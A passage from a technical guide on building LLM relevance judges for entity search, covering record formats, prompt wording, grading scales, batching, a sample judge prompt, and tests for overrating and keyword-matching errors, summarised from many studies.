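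Canedo's result may also be too optimistic for relevance judging. A model answering a question can ignore an irrelevant fact, but a relevance judge may give a 1 because of it, as Qwen seems to have done with the abstracts. It therefore seems safer to start with links relevant to likely queries and add others only if they improve the labels. For the office of Governing Mayor, the link to the incumbent is essential, but a list of every mayor since 1951 mostly adds names that could match some other query.

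### How to name the predicates

Some knowledge bases store predicates as codes that a reader has to look up. Wikidata's code for handedness, for example, is P552. Fitch and Kurtz (2026), in *Natural Language Access to Domain-Specific Metadata*, measured how much readable names help when a model writes database queries. They gave eight versions of Qwen a description of a brain-imaging database and 21 questions to turn into queries, then removed information from the description.

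| Description of the database in the prompt | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Readable names, with labels and explanatory comments | 100% |
| Readable names, without labels and comments | 81% |
| Short list of readable names | 62% |
| Generic names, as a dictionary | 19% |
| Generic names, as a graph | 5% |

Each figure is the best result from any model and prompt, and one question accounts for almost 5 percentage points. The task also overstates the effect on a judge, because one wrong name makes a query fail, while a judge only has to interpret the field. Still, the fall from 62% to 19% is too large for a few questions to explain.

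The comments are also useful. The comment for handedness lists the possible values (right, left, ambidextrous or unknown). A company's product database might contain `status_cd: 3`, which no public model could interpret. A single lookup table is enough to replace it with "status: discontinued".

### Which syntax to use

Canedo also wrote each set of 50 triples in seven formats. Four were standard formats for triples (Turtle, N-Triples, JSON-LD and RDF/XML), and the others were prose, a table and the graph database language Cypher. Testing six models on 125 questions in each format took 5,250 trials.

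Five formats scored almost the same, with F1 between 0.580 and 0.589. JSON-LD scored 0.503 and RDF/XML 0.495. Length doesn't explain the difference, since N-Triples was in the top group with an average of 2,383 tokens, while prose averaged only 644.

The gap between the best and worst format was 0.234 on questions that take one step through the graph, but only 0.036 on those that take three. It was also wider for the mid-tier models (0.160) than for the frontier ones (0.062). If that pattern continues, the choice of format will matter even less for the leading models of late 2026, none of which Canedo tested.

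Canedo attributes the two low scores to naming. JSON-LD and RDF/XML gave predicates only as Wikidata codes, while the other five formats, by Canedo's account, included readable names. On one-step questions, the scores for those five were within 0.021 of each other. But Canedo never tested the same format with and without names, so the study can't separate the effect of naming from that of syntax.

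If the paper's samples match what the models received, names can't be the whole explanation. The Turtle sample gives the predicates only as codes, with the objects' names in comments, and the RDF/XML sample contains the same information. Yet Turtle had the highest F1 of the seven and RDF/XML the lowest.

The small gap on three-step questions is also hard to interpret. All the one-step questions came from one benchmark and all the three-step questions from another. Changing the format can't help a model find answers that are missing from the triples. The triples contained the full answer to every one-step question, but to only 11 of the 23 three-step questions that Canedo could check.

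The most important limitation for relevance judging is that Canedo measured question answering. A judge usually checks one entity against one query, which resembles the one-step questions, where format appeared to matter most. But the result does not count against the JSON version of Müller's record above, because its keys are ordinary words. Canedo also did not test sentences like the one about Müller, since the "prose" format only ran the parts of each triple together, as in "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea."

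Ieng and colleagues did test proper sentences, on a task closer to judging. Their judge decided whether a candidate triple was true, and was given it either as a triple or as a sentence an LLM had written from it. The table gives F1, first without context and then with similar triples retrieved from the graph.

| Dataset | Sentence, no context | Triple, no context | Sentence, with context | Triple, with context |
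|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| CoDEx-M (from Wikidata) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| WN18RR (from a dictionary of word meanings) | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Socio-Economic (private, built by an LLM) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Neither sentences nor triples are best on every dataset. With context, sentences scored 0.07 higher on CoDEx-M, and triples scored 0.15 higher on WN18RR. The scores without context are less informative than they look. Half of the 500 test triples in each dataset were true, so a judge that always answered "true" would have an F1 of 0.67, and most of the results without context are close to that or below it.

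Mistral-7B correctly rejected the WN18RR candidate triple (theophrastaceae.n.01, member meronym, pistacia.n.01), which places the pistachio in a plant family it doesn't belong to. But it judged the same claim true when the triple was rewritten as "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree". The rewriting replaced the codes with everyday words and turned the triple into a sentence, so either change could have caused the switch.

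An LLM can change the meaning of a triple when it rewrites it as a sentence. When Ieng and colleagues simply asked for a sentence, the model did this to 38 of 500 triples (8%), and they warn that it tends to turn false triples into plausible statements. When they explicitly told it not to change the content, it converted all 500 correctly. For an entity record, a fixed template such as "[name] held the office of [office] from [start] to [end]" avoids the problem because ordinary code fills it in without changing the facts, even outdated ones.

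The best syntax also varies by model. *Lost in Serialization* (2025) tested several ways of writing out graphs for reasoning tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with JSON, while a model trained on one format did best with that format. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, was right 88% of the time with every format except one.

### Identifiers and missing values

Knowledge bases identify entities by internal codes, which rarely help a judge. One database layout that Fitch and Kurtz tested stored links as codes such as `study_101`, where a user would write "101". The best model answered 52% of the questions when the layout came with comments and 10% when it didn't. The codes were only one of the layout's difficulties, but they are easy to remove. A record should give the incumbent as "Kai Wegner", not as a Wikidata number. If the linked entity shares its name with others,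 the record can include a short description, such as "Michael Müller (politician, born 1964)".

Identifiers that people search for belong in the record. For example, someone who types a part number into a parts catalogue wants an exact match.

A missing value can mean several things. Wegner's record has no end date because he is still in office. Another politician's may have none because nobody entered it, and a company's record has no date of birth because the field doesn't apply. If the prompt leaves the field out, the judge has to infer which reason applies. Writing "end date: none, still in office" or "end date: unknown" makes this inference unnecessary, provided the knowledge base distinguishes the two.

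The product-labelling prompt in *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) lists the fields a product can have and warns that some may be absent. Such a warning could stop a judge from rejecting a red sofa because its record has no colour field. But it doesn't determine what grade the sofa should get, so the labelling rules need to cover that case for both people and the LLM.

### How to shorten a long record

Long descriptions cost money and may distract a weak judge. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries can replace full texts. GPT-4o summarised passages from three TREC collections in about 80 or 120 tokens. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, then judged the summaries and the full passages with the UMBRELA prompt.

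GPT-4o agreed with people about as well when it judged summaries as when it judged full passages. Its binary kappa, with grades 1 to 3 counting as relevant, was about 0.52, 0.49 and 0.40 on the three collections, and summarising changed each figure by less than 0.01. GPT-4o was stricter with summaries, though. On the 2024 collection it graded 21% of the full passages and 26% of the summaries as 0, compared with 37% for human assessors. The system rankings from its labels stayed close to the human ones, with Kendall's tau between 0.91 and 0.94 for summaries when the researchers scored systems by nDCG.

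Llama was far less stable. On the 2020 collection, it rated 54% of the full passages as 0, compared with 63% of the 120-token summaries and 30% of the 80-token ones. People rated 68% as 0. When the researchers scored systems by mean average precision, which uses binary labels, tau was 0.74 with full passages, 0.92 with the longer summaries and 0.60 with the shorter ones. A summary length that works well for one model may therefore produce poor labels with another.

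The savings were modest because the passages were already short. For about 20,000 pairs from the 2024 collection, 80-token summaries cut the cost of judging from $35 to $22.50. These figures exclude the cost of writing the summaries, so summarising pays off mainly when several judges or many queries share the same summary.

An entity record needs more care than a passage. GPT-4o wrote these summaries without seeing the query, so it had to guess which details would matter. It was told to keep names, dates and numbers, but a short summary of a politician's career could still easily leave out the date one term ended. It is probably better to summarise only the free-text description and copy the structured fields unchanged. If there are too many fields, code can select them by type, for example by keeping all public offices and dropping awards.

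### Supplied facts against the model's own knowledge

A prompt can tell the judge to use only the record, or it can let the judge also use what it learned in training. When Canedo tested models with no facts in the prompt, those told to use only the supplied facts had an F1 of 0.035, compared with 0.299 without that restriction. Rewording the instruction lowered the score to 0.019. The models evidently followed the instruction and withheld answers they could otherwise have given.

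It is still unknown whether the instruction worsens results when the right facts are present. Canedo's strict prompt required a fixed answer layout and the permissive one didn't, and the scoring program handled the two differently. The strict prompt scored either 0.045 lower or 0.039 higher than the permissive one, depending on how the program read the answers, and both differences were statistically significant. The effect is easier to measure with a relevance judge, because both prompts can ask for the same output, a single grade.

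Canedo also replaced each question's triples with those of an unrelated question.

| Facts in the prompt | Only supplied facts allowed | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Unrelated ones | 0.005 | 0.231 |

The F1 of 0.231 with unrelated facts came almost entirely from the models' memory. F1 was 0.551 on questions the models could already answer without help and 0.006 on the others. GPT-5 scored slightly higher with unrelated facts than with none (0.387 against 0.334), while Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027.

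A judge shown the wrong record would probably fail in a similar way. Suppose the prompt for Kai Wegner contains another politician's record. A judge that uses only the record would give a 0, which would look the same as a correct 0. A judge allowed to use its own knowledge might recognise Wegner's name and correctly give a 2, but this would hide the fault in the data. The judge would have no such knowledge of an internal product or a little-known person.

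The program that gathered Canedo's triples made a mix-up like this. For a question about where the poet Alexander Pope is buried, it picked the wrong Alexander and returned facts about Alexander von Humboldt and the racing driver Jenson Button. Canedo warns that models don't signal when the facts are wrong. Code should therefore check that the record's identifier matches the query-entity pair before the record goes into the prompt. Swapping records on purpose can show how much a judge relies on them.

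A record that contradicts the model's training is harder to handle than an unrelated record. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that LLMs grading answers often failed to follow the reference answer when it conflicted with what they had learned. The researchers created these conflicts by swapping reference answers, so some of the references looked implausible. *Task Matters* (2025) describes GPT-4o rejecting an answer that matched the supplied text but was factually wrong, and warns that the problem may be worse in stronger models. Instructing the model to use only the record makes it less likely to judge from its training instead, but can't rule this out.

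Whether the judge should follow the record or use its own knowledge depends on what the labels are for. A judge labelling an older collection such as DBpedia-Entity v2 should follow the record, and the prompt should state the collection's date. For a live search engine with sparse records of famous people, the judge's own knowledge can fill gaps. But it will fill more of them for celebrities than for obscure entities, so systems that return famous names may get an unfair advantage. In a company database, following the record is the better default because an entity's fame shouldn't affect its label.

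### Choosing a format by testing it

The best format depends on the model and dataset, so a team should compare two or three on its own data. Reasonable candidates are plain "field: value" lines, sentences from a template, and JSON with readable keys. A few hundred human-labeled query-entity pairs are enough for a first test. The pairs should include difficult cases such as people with the same name, former office-holders, and records that are nearly empty or very long.

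Every format has to be tested on the same pairs. Canedo found no advantage for 25 triples over the answer path alone when both were compared on the same 77 questions. An earlier comparison had given an F1 of 0.74 against 0.59 because the 25-triple version had run on an easier set of questions. Everything else should stay fixed too, including the model, the question, the fields and their names. Canedo retracted another finding, that graph facts hurt on harder questions, because only the prompts with facts had included the instruction to use nothing else.

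The comparison then depends on the pairs that the model labels differently under the two formats. Suppose that formats A and B give the same binary label on 360 of 400 pairs. On the remaining 40, A matches the human label 26 times and B 14 times. A's agreement with the human labels is 3 percentage points higher, but if the formats were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. That is weak evidence for A, and if B uses half as many tokens, B may be the better choice.

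The team should compare sensitivity and specificity as well as kappa. Running one format twice shows how many labels change by chance. The team should then test the best-scoring format on a fresh set of labelled pairs, because the best of three scores is partly luck and tends to overstate how well that format does. If the team changes the model, it should test again.

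## Wording the question and choosing the scale

Besides the entity record, the prompt has to contain a definition of relevance. The definition should distinguish the three cases in the mayor example: a direct answer, a helpful lead and an unrelated entity. The helpful lead needs the most careful description, because "helpful" can cover almost anything related to the topic.

### How the definition changes the grade

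One query in DBpedia-Entity v2 is "Professional sports teams in Philadelphia". The Philadelphia Athletics, a baseball team, left the city after the 1954 season. The three definitions below all sound reasonable, but each leads to a different grade for the team.

| Definition in the prompt | Grade for the Athletics |
|---|---|
| 2 for any team that has ever had its home in Philadelphia | 2 |
| 2 for a team based there now, 1 for anything else related to the topic | 1 |
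| 2 for a team based there now, 1 for an entity whose record leads the searcher to such a team | 0 |

If the prompt doesn't define relevance, the model may apply different definitions to different queries.

Existing label sets differ on what a grade of 1 means. UMBRELA gives a 1 to a passage that seems related to the query but doesn't answer it, while DBpedia-Entity v2 reserves a 1 for an entity that helps the searcher find the answer. A team that copied UMBRELA's definitions but counted grade 1 as relevant, as the CIKM study of entity judging does, would accept every entity loosely connected with sport in Philadelphia.

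### The steps of the UMBRELA prompt

Upadhyay and colleagues print the whole UMBRELA prompt, which has five parts:

1. It asks for a whole number from 0 to 3 and defines each grade.
2. An "important instruction" describes grades 1 to 3 again in other words.
3. The query and the passage follow.
4. The model then works through four steps. It considers the intent behind the search, measures how well the passage matches a likely intent, measures how trustworthy the passage is, and weighs these to reach a final score.
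5. The model must output only the final score, without any reasoning.

The two descriptions of the grades don't quite agree. The first requires the exact answer for a 3, while the second gives a 3 to a passage that refers "only and entirely" to the topic. A passage entirely about Berlin's mayors that never names the current one would get a 1 under the first description but could get a 3 under the second. A new prompt should define each grade once.

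The last part also limits what the steps can do. GPT-4o, the model behind the original UMBRELA, answers directly without outputting its scores for match and trustworthiness, so nobody can check them.

Some of the prompt's wording makes little sense for entities. Grade 2 covers an answer "hidden amongst extraneous information", but nearly every entity record contains fields irrelevant to the query. Trustworthiness is also a poor criterion when all the records come from the same knowledge base. These problems may be why the CIKM researchers had to adapt the prompt.

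### What happens when different people write the prompt

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, asked 15 people and 15 LLMs to each write three relevance-judgment prompts (binary, graded and pairwise) from the same guidelines. The people had all published in information retrieval and had worked with LLMs. After removing unusable prompts, they had 72, half from people and half from LLMs. They tested these prompts with GPT-4o and two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on passages from the 2020 and 2021 TREC Deep Learning tracks.

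The table gives average agreement with the human labels, with the variance in brackets. The binary and graded figures are kappas. The pairwise figure is the share of pairs in which the model preferred the better passage in both orders.

| Judge | Prompts written by | Binary | Graded | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLMs | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.849 (0.000) |
| GPT-4o | people | 0.270 (0.098) | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.578 (0.139) |
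| Llama 3.2 | LLMs | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.439 (0.066) |
| Llama 3.2 | people | 0.167 (0.041) | 0.102 (0.003) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| Mistral | LLMs | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.574 (0.014) |
| Mistral | people | 0.243 (0.051) | 0.004 (0.005) | 0.442 (0.073) |

Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that binary and pairwise judging are the least sensitive to wording and that graded judging is highly sensitive. But in their own results, graded judging had a lower variance than binary judging in five of the six rows, and a lower variance than pairwise judging also in five. The difference is largest for prompts written by people. With GPT-4o, the variance for those prompts was 0.098 for binary judging and 0.139 for pairwise judging, but only 0.001 for graded judging.

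The small graded variances aren't evidence for graded judging either. The two small models had average graded kappas of about 0.10 or less, so their agreement had little room to fall. Only the GPT-4o rows allow a fair comparison, and in those rows agreement under the graded prompts was stable but low.

A few broken prompts could explain most of the spread. If a third of the human-written pairwise prompts had failed completely with GPT-4o and the rest had done as well as the LLM-written ones, the average would be 0.57 and the variance 0.16, close to the reported 0.58 and 0.14. If this is what happened, the results show that an expert's prompt can fail outright, more than that every small change of wording matters. A test on a few dozen labelled pairs would reveal such a failure.

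The study also included the UMBRELA prompt for graded judging, which was the only prompt to do consistently well, ranking among the best with all three models. Models also differ in how well they agree with people under the same prompt, according to the review of earlier work in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026).

### Small changes of wording in newer models

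In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions that differed only in wording. They also repeated each instruction unchanged so they could subtract the disagreement that occurs without rewording. Rewording reduced agreement somewhat on all four tasks. The drop was about three times as large for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 as for the next most affected task. This fits the claim that ratings are more sensitive to wording than choices, but the ratings and choices came from different tasks. In the relevance task, judges chose between two passages, which was fairly easy because one had the top human grade and the other had a 0.

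In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested how a prompt's tone affects graded relevance judgments. They kept UMBRELA's grade definitions fixed and changed only the text around them, from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely polite. Eight models judged passages from TREC 2019 and 2020, with three versions of each of five tones.

The prompt's tone hardly affected most models, except DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.48 with both the rudest and the politest wording. Both made it stricter, which brought it closer to the human assessors because it had been more lenient than they were. Across the models, kappa tended to rise when a tone moved the average grade towards the human average and to fall when it moved the grade away. The labels' effect on rankings was smaller, with nDCG changing by no more than 0.011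 on average. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so they differed in more than tone.

One very polite version was an outlier, cutting Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. Two equally polite versions caused no such drop, so a team could not have predicted this from its tone.

A higher kappa after rewording therefore doesn't prove that the judge is better at telling relevant items from irrelevant ones. The abstracts in the CIKM study raised kappa similarly, by changing how many entities Qwen accepted. If a new wording raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse, it has mainly moved the judge's cutoff for relevance.

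### Spelling out what the searcher wants

A short query omits much of what the searcher wants, so TREC's older collections give assessors a topic with three parts: a title (used as the query), a description of what the searcher has in mind, and a narrative stating what counts as relevant. Collections built from query logs have only the query.

*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* tests whether an LLM can write the missing parts. The researchers varied the source material they gave the writing model and put the resulting topic in the judge's prompt. The table shows kappas over all grades for one judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

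| What the judge received | Robust04 | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection's own topic | 0.56 (full topic by people) | 0.41 (query only) | 0.39 (query only) |
| Topic written by an LLM from the query | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Topic written by an LLM from the query, one relevant and one irrelevant document | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Having the LLM elaborate on the query alone brought no clear gain, presumably because the query gave it too little information about what the searcher wanted. The contrast between a relevant and an irrelevant document gave the LLM information about both the searcher's need and how strict the assessors were. One example of each produced most of the improvement. On Robust04, where the assessors had written many of the topics, the human topics still performed much better.

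Fuller topics also made the LLM judges stricter. Given only the query, four LLMs labeled 71% of the 2019 passages and 63% of the 2020 passages relevant, counting grades of 1 and above. With a full LLM-written topic, these figures fell to 60% and 51%. The judges were still too lenient, since people labeled only 44% and 32% relevant. The LLMs also agreed with each other more when given the full topics.

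The gain from the contrastive prompt is small compared with the effect of changing the model. Averaged over four judges, the prompt raised kappa by 0.03 on the 2019 collection and 0.02 on the 2020 collection, compared with a topic written from the query alone. On Robust04, the choice of judge accounted for 78% of the variation in kappa.

These were documents and passages, but the method should suit entity queries, which often have only two or three words. For the mayor query, the description might be "The searcher wants the person who now heads Berlin's city government." The narrative could add that former mayors are irrelevant and that the office itself is partly relevant. An LLM could draft such text from one good and one bad entity per query, and a person could check it much faster than label the whole pool.

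### Judging by separate criteria

You can ask the model several narrow questions instead of one broad one. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, split relevance into exactness (how precisely the passage answers the query), coverage (how much of it is about the query), topicality (whether it is about the whole subject, not just one word) and contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). The model grades each criterion from 0 to 3 in a separate call. In a fifth call, it receives the query, the passage and the four grades, and gives a final grade.

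Their simpler variant adds up the four grades. A total of 10 to 12 gets a final grade of 3, 7 to 9 gets a 2, 5 or 6 gets a 1, and anything lower gets a 0. This needs no fifth call to the model, but the researchers had to tune the cutoffs on labelled data.

With the small model Llama 3 8B, the five-call method came second at ranking systems among the 42 sets of labels that Rahmani and colleagues released, with a Kendall's tau of 0.95. But its kappa over four grades was only 0.18, compared with 0.29 for UMBRELA with GPT-4o. By Farzi and Dietz's counts, the judge gave a 2 or 3 to 60% of the pairs, while people gave those grades to 27%, which explains the low kappa. The judge seems to have overrated passages from all the systems about equally, so their ranking stayed accurate, but the labels would be poor training data.

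Some of the four criteria may be unnecessary. On the same data, topicality alone ranked the systems as well as the full set. With the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the full method was slightly better than UMBRELA on two of three collections and slightly worse on the third. It was also more than five times slower than UMBRELA with Llama 3 8B. Using criteria therefore makes the most sense with small models, or when someone will read the separate grades.

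That second reason could matter more for entities than for passages. Coverage means little for a record, but a judge could decide whether the entity has the right type, meets the stated conditions, and meets them on the relevant date. For Müller and the mayor query, the answers would be yes, yes and no. A person can check each answer against a field in the record, and ordinary code can often answer the question without an LLM. Nobody seems to have tested such criteria on entity labels.

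### Binary, graded or pairwise

A binary question is easy to define and check, but it makes the model choose the cutoff and discards the difference between an answer and a useful lead. Grades preserve that difference and let a team move the cutoff later without judging every entity again.

Agreement is lower on the exact grade than on a binary label. In the original UMBRELA tests, kappa over four grades was 0.31 to 0.37, about 0.1 below the binary figures. Upadhyay and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched about 75% of the human 0s and 50% of the 1s, but only 30% of the 2s and 45% of the 3s. The boundary between "some answer" and "the exact answer" was evidently hard to apply. Entity judges may not need that distinction, since an entity usually either is an answer or isn't. Three grades are enough for the cases in the definition above.

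*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compared all three types of question, along with methods that split a query into smaller facts or questions. According to Farzi and Dietz, pairwise preferences agreed best with the human labels, while binary and graded labels better reproduced the ranking of systems. Because a whole pool contains so many pairs, pairwise judging best suits a narrow task such as choosing between two entities with the same name.

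### Which numbers to put on the scale

Two 2026 studies suggest that the numbers themselves affect the answers, though neither includes relevance judging.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six LLMs rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The tasks included rating sentence similarity, toxicity and summary quality. They compared the average human and average LLM scores using the intraclass correlation, a measure of absolute agreement on which 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale (0.85), followed by 0–100 (0.84) and 0–10 (0.81).

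These gaps are small, and the ranking of the scales changed with the task. Sentence similarity, perhaps the task closest to judging relevance, did best on 0–100, but each task had only 25 items. Raters could also use fractions, so the 0–5 scale allowed more than six grades. The study's results don't justify replacing a three-grade entity scale with a 0–5 one.

Jo, Kim and Hee (*Change the Number, Change the Answer*, 2026) had five 2026 models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. They changed one feature of the scale at a time: the number of points, whether it allowed decimals, or whether it included negative numbers. When they converted all scores to a 0-to-1 range, a single change moved a score by about 0.10 on average. It also put about 20% of the texts in a different category when they divided the range into low, middle and high. Adding a detailed rubric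 made almost no difference.

Toxicity was by far the most affected, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, while sentiment runs between two opposites. Relevance also starts from none, so it may be similarly sensitive, though one such task is weak evidence. Jo and colleagues recommend that such scales start at the absence of the quality and omit negative numbers, so an unrelated entity would score 0 rather than −1.

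Using words instead of numbers for the scale seems to make little difference. In the labels from Rahmani and colleagues, one team ran UMBRELA on GPT-4o both ways, and kappa was 0.29 with numbers and 0.27 with verbal grades such as "highly relevant". The judge and the human labellers should use the same scale with the same definitions. Changing the scale midway makes the old and new labels hard to compare.

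### Asking for reasons first

An LLM writes its output in order, so a reason can influence the grade only if the model writes it first. A reason written after the grade may only justify it. The collection from Rahmani and colleagues contains several pairs of runs with and without reasons, all on the same passages. Kappa here covers four grades, and the Llama figures are averages of three runs.

| Judge | Kappa, grade only | Kappa, reasons first | Tau, grade only | Tau, reasons first |
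|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 16k | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4 32k | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Giving reasons helped the three OpenAI models a little, with the smallest gain for the strongest model. Llama's kappa didn't change, and its system ranking got worse. All four models are old, and newer ones often reason before answering without being told to. More reasoning isn't always better. In the tone study by Zhang and Li, the one model built to reason used 120% more reasoning tokens with rude prompts than with neutral ones, and agreed least with people.

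For entities, the better argument for asking the model to give reasons is that people can check them. A person can compare "End date is 2021-12-21, so not the current mayor" with the record in seconds. One sentence naming the decisive field is enough for this, and over 50,000 pairs it uses far fewer tokens than a paragraph for each.

### One entity at a time or several

Putting many items in one prompt saves money because the instructions appear only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, cite a study of social-science texts in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. But individual labels can change even when average accuracy barely does.

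To measure these changes, Xie and Alanwar had models judge the same 2,000 items per task in different random batches of 25. On two tasks, spotting harmful comments and grading short answers, five small open models changed 11% to 22% of their decisions when the batches changed. Larger models with 14 to 32 billion parameters changed 6% to 15%. Renaming the items or rewording the instruction had much less effect. Yet on a standard measure of how well scores separate positive from negative items, the small models' results in batches differed by at most 0.033 from their results when judging items one at a time.

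This happens because the model has read all the other items, and its own earlier verdicts, before it writes the next one. Swapping in earlier verdicts from another batch changed 7% to 23% of decisions, and swapping the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. Taking a majority vote over nine shuffled orders of a batch still left more than half of the changes between batches. On an easy task, deciding whether a review was favourable, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

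Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) argue for judging passages in batches in *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*. They had the model judge passages repeatedly, changing the selection or order each time, and combined the answers. Repetition helped batches more than single items because it exposed the model to more varied prompts. On a legal search collection, repeating single-item calls raised GPT-4o's nDCG only from 0.449 to 0.468. Their study measures the quality of a ranking, while the other measures the stability of each decision, so the two don't contradict each other.

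Judging entities one at a time is the safer default for a test collection, because its labels should stay valid when a new system adds new entities. In a batch, an entity's label can depend on which other entities the search systems returned. That context could help in some cases. For example, a model given Wegner's record beside Müller's can infer that Müller is no longer mayor, even if his end date is missing. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time with a cached prefix, meaning that the provider stores the processed opening of the prompt and reuses it. This recovers much of the cost if everything that stays the same comes first and the entity record comes last.

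### A sample prompt for an entity judge

The prompt below is an illustration that nobody has tested against human labels. It defines each of three grades once, states what the searcher wants, and requires a short reason before the grade. The record comes last so that the rest can be cached. The correct grade for the record shown is 0.

```
Judge how relevant one entity is to a search query.
Today's date is 5 December 2026.
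Use only the entity record. Do not add facts from memory.
```

Grades
2 = The entity is a correct answer to the query today.
1 = The entity is not an answer, but its record names an answer
    or links directly to one.
0 = Neither of these applies. Sharing a word, a place or a topic
    with the query is not enough. An entity that was an answer only
    in the past gets 0, unless the query asks about the past.

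If the record lacks a fact you need to choose between two grades,
give the lower grade and name the missing field.

First write one sentence naming the field or fields that decide
the grade. Then write the grade on a new line, in this form:
Grade: 0, 1 or 2

Query: Who is the mayor of Berlin?
What the searcher wants: the person who now heads the city
government of Berlin, Germany.

Entity record
Name: Michael Müller
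Description: German politician, born 1964
Position held: Governing Mayor of Berlin
Start date: 2014-12-11
End date: 2021-12-21
```

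## Systematic errors and how to detect them

An LLM judge with a good prompt can still make the same mistake repeatedly. Such mistakes may not average out across search systems, and a single kappa figure doesn't reveal them. Each error below needs its own test, usually on a few dozen to a few hundred query-entity pairs.

### Overrating

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of overrating. It tested four small open models on passages from TREC 2019 and 2020, using variations of the UMBRELA prompt. On a binary scale, where only human grades 2 and 3 counted as relevant, the models overrated 19% to 45% of the passages and underrated 2% to 11%. On the four-grade scale, they overrated 45% to 67%, mostly by giving an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2.

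The binary percentages exaggerate how lenient some of the models are. Most of the passages were irrelevant, so the models had more chances to overrate a passage than to underrate one. The paper's kappas imply that people called about 27% of the 2019 passages relevant, and that share can be used to calculate sensitivity and specificity.

| Judge, TREC 2019 | Overrated | Underrated | Sensitivity | Specificity |
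|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 38% | 4% | 86% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19% | 11% | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% | 7% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21% | 6% | 77% | 72% |

Only Gemma was strongly lenient. Mistral misjudged nearly the same share of relevant and irrelevant passages, yet it overrated three times as many as it underrated. Llama missed 41% of the relevant passages and wrongly accepted 26% of the irrelevant ones, so telling it to be stricter could make its labels worse. But all four models labelled more passages relevant than people did, which inflates the search systems' scores.

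Yu and colleagues conclude that LLMs may be better suited to binary labels. But they found less overrating when they asked for grades and converted them to binary labels than when they asked for binary labels directly. Counting only grades of 2 or higher as relevant hides the common mistake of giving a 1 instead of a 0, because both grades become "not relevant". The entity study on DBpedia-Entity v2 counted grade 1 as relevant, so the same mistake produces a false positive there.

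To detect overrating in entity labels, a team can cross-tabulate the judge's grades with human ones and calculate the error rate separately for each human grade. The pairs that people graded 0 matter most. If the judge accepts 28 of 100 such pairs, its true error rate on them is probably between 20% and 38%, which is precise enough to distinguish a judge like Gemma from one like Qwen. The sample should come from the real pool, because entities picked at random from the knowledge base are too easy to reject.

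### Entities that share words with the query

One cause of overrating is that the judge treats matching words as evidence of relevance. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on TREC passages. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

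To test the cause directly, the researchers then strung together 100 random words, inserted the query at a random position and asked for a grade from 0 to 3. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top grade to about 26% of these passages. Two longer prompts reduced the error. When the researchers inserted the query into real but irrelevant passages instead, GPT-4 erred more often, though it usually gave only a 1. GPT-4o was much less susceptible, especially with the random words.

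The basic prompt often agreed well with people, as measured by kappa, but was easier to fool on this test than the longer prompts. Its "irrelevant" labels were also more reliable than its "relevant" ones. With this prompt, Claude 3 Opus was right on 92% of the passages it called irrelevant but only 49% of those it called relevant. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, at 84% and 69%.

Yu and colleagues separated matching words from matching meaning by adding one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the model had graded 0. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of these:

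- an answer that avoided both "goldfish" and "grow"
- a statement that merely listed the two words as an example of word grouping
- the query itself

Repeating the query caused the most errors. It led Gemma to give the top grade to most of the irrelevant passages, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. Listing the words also raised Gemma's grades, but Qwen still gave mostly 0s.

When the real answer was added, most models gave a 1 or a 2. Under UMBRELA's definitions, an answer hidden among irrelevant text gets a 2, so the 2s are correct here and only the 1s and 0s are clear errors. Yu and colleagues, however, regard the lack of 3s as a failure to recognise meaning without matching words.

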